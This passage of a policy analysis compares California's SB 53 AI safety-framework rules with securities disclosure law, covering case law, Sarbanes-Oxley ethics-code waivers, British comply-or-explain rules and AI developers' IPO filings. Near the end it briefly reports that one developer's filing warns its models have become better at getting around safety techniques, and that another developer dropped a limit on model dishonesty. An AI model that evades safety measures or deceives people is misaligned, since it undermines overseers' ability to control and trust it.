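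Courts have examined whether a company's warnings reflected its actual risks. In Asher v. Baxter (2004), a federal appeals court in Chicago let a suit proceed against a medical products company whose warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. Without internal evidence, the court could not tell whether the company had named the main risks it knew about.

SB 53's closest equivalent to the safe harbour is its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which the California Legislature's analysis lists among the amendments to the bill. The exception covers more kinds of statement than the safe harbour but is harder to satisfy, because a careless statement about catastrophic risk fails the test of reasonableness. The 1995 act protects even a careless forecast unless the company knew it was false.

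Copying the safe harbour into SB 53 word for word would achieve nothing, because it applies only to private lawsuits and SB 53 doesn't allow any. A useful version would have to limit what the Attorney General can do, for example by excusing a developer for missing an outside test if it had warned that the laboratory might be fully booked. The danger is that developers would attach a long list of warnings to every plan, as listed companies already do.

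### Codes of conduct

Shareholders have often sued when a company's behaviour contradicted its code of ethics, and they have usually lost. In Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard (2017), the chief executive had broken the company's code after publicly praising its high standards. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the company. It called such codes "inherently aspirational", as The D&O Diary (2017) reports, and held that the company's statements about its code were not "objectively verifiable". The shareholders also argued that the company should have disclosed the violations, but this failed, according to the law firm Benesch, because Hewlett-Packard had never suggested that everyone would follow the code.

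The Second Circuit in New York reached a similar result in Singh v. Cigna (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had described its efforts to follow Medicare rules while seriously violating them. Applying the "total mix" test, the court found the statements too tentative and generic to change a reasonable investor's view, according to Justia's *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019). Securities Law Alert's *Second Circuit* (2019) quotes the court as saying that such statements "do not invite reasonable reliance".

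Companies can still be liable for more specific statements. Mondaq's account of Cigna notes that a company that describes its compliance system "in confident detail" may be giving an actionable assurance. Three months after the Cigna decision, a New York judge let shareholders proceed against the jeweller Signet over what its codes said about sexual harassment and promotion on merit. Securities Law Alert's *Southern District of New York* (2019) reports that the judge did not think Cigna had made codes of conduct immune from suit. Signet later settled for $240 million.

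Under these cases, companies benefit from being vague. The law firm Dorsey (2019) read *Cigna* as guidance on how companies should describe their compliance, since the court had treated the company's remarks about complicated regulations as a sign of caution. A developer's lawyer could give the same advice about a safety framework. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wondered whether Anthropic had called some of its aims "public goals" rather than commitments in order to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

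SB 53 closes part of this gap because California's Attorney General only has to show that a developer broke its framework, whereas Hewlett-Packard's shareholders had to show that the code misled them. A developer that wrote "we will test every model" couldn't defend itself by saying that frameworks are aspirational. The developer could still use that defence against a claim that its framework or a voluntary policy was misleading, and a court that followed Hewlett-Packard might accept it for loosely worded goals.

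### The duty to update

A company that discovers its statement was false from the start generally has to correct it. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company must also update a statement that was true when made but later became misleading. The Seventh Circuit held in Stransky v. Cummins Engine (1995) that there is no duty to update, while the Third Circuit recognises a narrow one.

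The Third Circuit's decision in Weiner v. Quaker Oats (1997) is the closer match for a safety framework. Quaker had told investors its target ratio of debt to capital. It then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, a deal that would push the ratio well above the target, without correcting what it had told them. The court let the shareholders' claim go ahead because investors could reasonably have expected Quaker to tell them if the target changed.

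SB 53 is clear when a developer edits its framework, since a material edit starts the 30-day period. It isn't clear when a developer changes its plans without changing the published text, as when it privately cancels the outside reviews promised in its voluntary policy. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the promise becomes misleading once the company decides to cancel. Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, the later decision doesn't make the promise misleading, because the company made the statement when it published the policy, and it was true then. SB 53 prohibits a developer from "making" a misleading statement, which gives the company a decent argument for the Seventh Circuit's approach.

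Securities law makes this gap less important by requiring listed companies to report every quarter and to announce certain events within four business days. Each report is a new statement that must be accurate on the day it is made. SB 53's transparency reports could work the same way for a company that keeps releasing models, if the reports repeat the promise.

### Ethics codes after Enron

The closest match for SB 53's revision duty is section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Enron's board had let senior executives take lucrative stakes in partnerships that did business with the company, despite a code of ethics that restricted such conflicts of interest. Congress responded by requiring listed companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers and to announce any changes or waivers. The SEC implemented this through Item 5.05 of Form 8-K, which companies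 use to report important events, and extended the requirement to codes for chief executives.

| | Item 5.05 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The company's own code of ethics for top executives | The developer's own safety framework |
| Changes to disclose | Amendments, except technical, administrative or other non-substantive ones | Material modifications |
| Departures from the text | The company must disclose waivers, including tacit ones | No separate duty to disclose, but the departure is itself a violation |
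| Deadline | Four business days | 30 days |
| Explanation | A brief description of the amendment or waiver | A justification |
| Place | An SEC filing or the company's website | The developer's website |

In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller tested whether companies complied with section 406. The 200 listed companies they picked at random had disclosed one waiver among them under the section in five years. A separate rule makes companies report transactions with their own executives, so the researchers could check those reports for conflicts of interest that should have produced a waiver. They found 33 apparent violations of section 406, and another 70 instances in which the company stayed within the law because its code was too weak to forbid the conflict.

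Rodrigues and Stegemoller found that all listed companies together filed only 36 waivers with the SEC in six years. That understates the total, because companies mostly announced waivers on their websites, according to Compliance Week. But share prices generally did not react to the 36 filings, which suggests that companies were disclosing harmless waivers and not disclosing worse ones.

The 70 weak codes are the best evidence from securities law that companies write thin documents when the law holds them to their own words. But in *Placebo Statutes?*, a reply to the study, Langevoort (2010) points out that a sound code needn't ban every conflict of interest. Corporate law normally allows a conflict if the executive discloses it and independent directors find it fair, so some of the 70 codes may have followed ordinary practice. The count also doesn't show how many of those companies had stricter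 codes before 2002.

Langevoort's account of how the rule lost its force is just as relevant to California. The SEC defined a waiver as approval of a "material departure" from the code, or failure to act on one. If a code allows conflicts that the board approves, it is unclear whether an approval is a departure. An American Bar Association committee told the SEC that it was not, and asked it to say so in the rule. The SEC adopted the rule without answering. Langevoort suspects that the committee's reading then spread quickly among securities lawyers, and knows of no prominent case in which the SEC challenged it. One company wrote into its code that an approval was not a waiver.

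The committee also argued that interpreting the code and concluding that it permits certain conduct should not count as a waiver. OpenAI defended its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex in much the same way.

Something similar could happen to "material modification", since a few law firms advise most of the industry. Langevoort doesn't think lawyers must fill gaps that Congress and the regulator have left open, and developers' lawyers will probably agree. It would be much easier for the Attorney General to issue a page of guidance now than to change a narrow reading after every developer has adopted it.

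Still, the Attorney General has an easier job than the SEC had. Only a handful of developers file frameworks under SB 53, and specialists read every revision. Section 406 was also a minor part of a huge statute, and the SEC had to write the rules for it within months, alongside far more important ones. Langevoort doubts that the section ever had much potential.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller wanted to abolish the waiver rule and make companies immediately disclose any transaction with a top executive, whatever their codes said. SB 53 could take the same approach. For example, a developer would have to announce that it had deployed, without outside testing, a model able to help novices make biological weapons, even if its framework never promised such testing. Weakening the framework would no longer reduce what the developer had to disclose.

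Neither work covers amendments in much detail, though amendments resemble framework revisions more than waivers do. In *Commonality in Codes of Ethics*, Forster, Loughran and McDonald (2009) found that large American companies often used identical sentences in their codes. Similar copying in safety frameworks would not be surprising, given the sentence that xAI's framework shares with OpenAI's.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

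Researchers have mostly used earnings forecasts, which are voluntary, to study whether fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure. If it does, companies should issue more forecasts when the law gives them more protection from lawsuits.

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) tested this by comparing forecasts from 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies before and after the 1995 safe harbour. More companies issued earnings and sales forecasts afterward, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies that had been more likely to face lawsuits, as expected if the safe harbour caused it. Without that pattern, the technology boom of the late 1990s would explain the increase equally well.

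In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies sued in 827 shareholder class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies gave investors less information after the suits than before, even though the safe harbour was in force throughout. A company in trouble might stop forecasting because its future is uncertain, so the lawsuits may not explain the whole decline.

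Later work uses changes in the law that individual companies didn't cause. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) compared companies as different states adopted laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies covered by the new laws issued more forecasts and made more voluntary filings, which is good evidence that the threat of lawsuits had discouraged disclosure.

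*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) examined three legal changes, including a 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling that made securities fraud harder to plead. It found that companies made fewer forecasts when their risk of a lawsuit fell and more when it rose. The effect came mainly from forecasts of bad news. A company that warns investors early is harder to sue when its share price later drops, so liability gives it a reason to disclose bad news.

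These results can all be right because legal risk affects promises and warnings differently. A safety commitment is a promise, and adding one gives a developer no legal protection, so the studies that found a chilling effect are probably more relevant to commitments. The Houston study is more relevant to risk assessments and incident reports, where liability might make developers more candid.

Even so, the securities evidence probably overstates how much SB 53 will discourage developers from making commitments. Signet's settlement was 240 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, and shareholders' lawyers look for cases because they earn a share of what they recover. A company also has more control over whether it runs a test than over next year's profit. But a forecast expires within a year or so, while a commitment binds the developer until it goes through the burdensome process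 of withdrawing it.

### "Comply or explain" in Britain

A rule for British listed companies resembles SB 53's justification duty more than any American rule does. Since the 1990s, a governance code has recommended, for example, that independent directors make up much of the board. A company may ignore a recommendation, but it has to say so and explain why.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it frequently gave investors standard explanations with little information about their own circumstances. A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the advisory firm RiskMetrics, found a similar problem elsewhere in Europe, where companies departing from their national codes failed to explain themselves adequately in over 60%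 of cases.

The rise in compliance is weak evidence that requiring AI developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks will deter them from weakening those frameworks. Some companies apparently preferred following a recommendation to justifying a departure from it. But they may also have complied because investors expected it or because competitors were complying, and complying on paper often took little effort.

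Investors didn't always care about the explanations. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, studied large companies that repeatedly departed from the code and found that investors seemed to tolerate this when the shares performed well. Customers who are happy with an AI company's models may be just as tolerant.

AI developers have even more opportunity to write boilerplate under SB 53 than companies have under the British rule. A British company explains its departure from a public code written by an outside body, so investors know exactly what it has declined to do, whereas a developer explains how it has departed from its own previous framework, which it may already have removed from its website.

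### Where the comparison fails

An investor who dislikes what a company discloses can sell the shares, and one whom the company has misled can sue. Both reactions cost the company money without government action. A person who might die in an epidemic started with an AI model's help can do neither. Customers can stop buying, but they choose a model for its usefulness to them, and an unsafe one may still meet their needs.

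Investors also get numbers they can compare. Every listed American company prepares its accounts under common standards, and an independent auditor checks them. Investors can therefore tell whether one company earned more than another, and a false figure is relatively easy to prove. AI developers, by contrast, choose their own tests, thresholds and definitions of acceptable risk. Even the audits that Illinois will require only check a developer's conduct against its own framework, not against a common standard.

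The most important difference is who bears the harm. When a company hides a falling profit, the losses fall on its shareholders, whom the disclosure rules protect. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people other than the developer's shareholders, who could lose no more than their shares were worth. An accident that did $500 billion of damage would bankrupt a $100 billion company, but $400 billion of that damage would never appear in its share price. The State of AI similarly objects to relying on securities law for AI risk, arguing that the law's materiality rules and safe harbours assume the worst outcome is financial.

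This also affects the test of materiality. A reasonable investor might not care that a developer had dropped an expensive safeguard, or might be pleased. A California court that adopted the TSC test would have to replace the investor with a reader who cares about public safety, and SB 53 doesn't describe that reader.

### What AI companies tell investors

Some developers now have to satisfy both AI transparency laws and securities disclosure law. Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years. SpaceX, which already owned xAI, filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its first public sale of shares, on 20 May 2026. Anthropic filed its own on 26 October. *As SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic plan blockbuster IPOs* (2026), a commentary for CNA, discusses whether going public would make these companies more accountable.

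On the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic chose to describe its public benefit status and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, but not its Responsible Scaling Policy or Frontier Compliance Framework. Neither document appears in the ten main takeaways that Mowshowitz (2026) drew from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The filing is roughly 300 pages long, so it may well describe them elsewhere.

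Anthropic is much more forthcoming about danger in general. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, that its ability to measure their alignment may decline, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

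Securities law encourages this combination of long warnings and few promises. A company is liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if the mistake was honest, except for losses it proves the falsehood didn't cause. The 1995 safe harbour doesn't cover a company's first public offering. A lawyer would therefore be nervous about promising in an S-1 that the company will test every model, but would readily add another page on how the tests might fail.

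Once a developer has listed its shares, investors may treat its safety framework as a statement to them. For example, if SpaceX had told investors that xAI would not deploy a model with a dishonesty rate above 50%, they could have asked why nobody warned them before xAI dropped the limit in June. But to recover damages, they would have to show that the change cost them money, which could be hard because dropping a limit on what a developer can release may make it more profitable.
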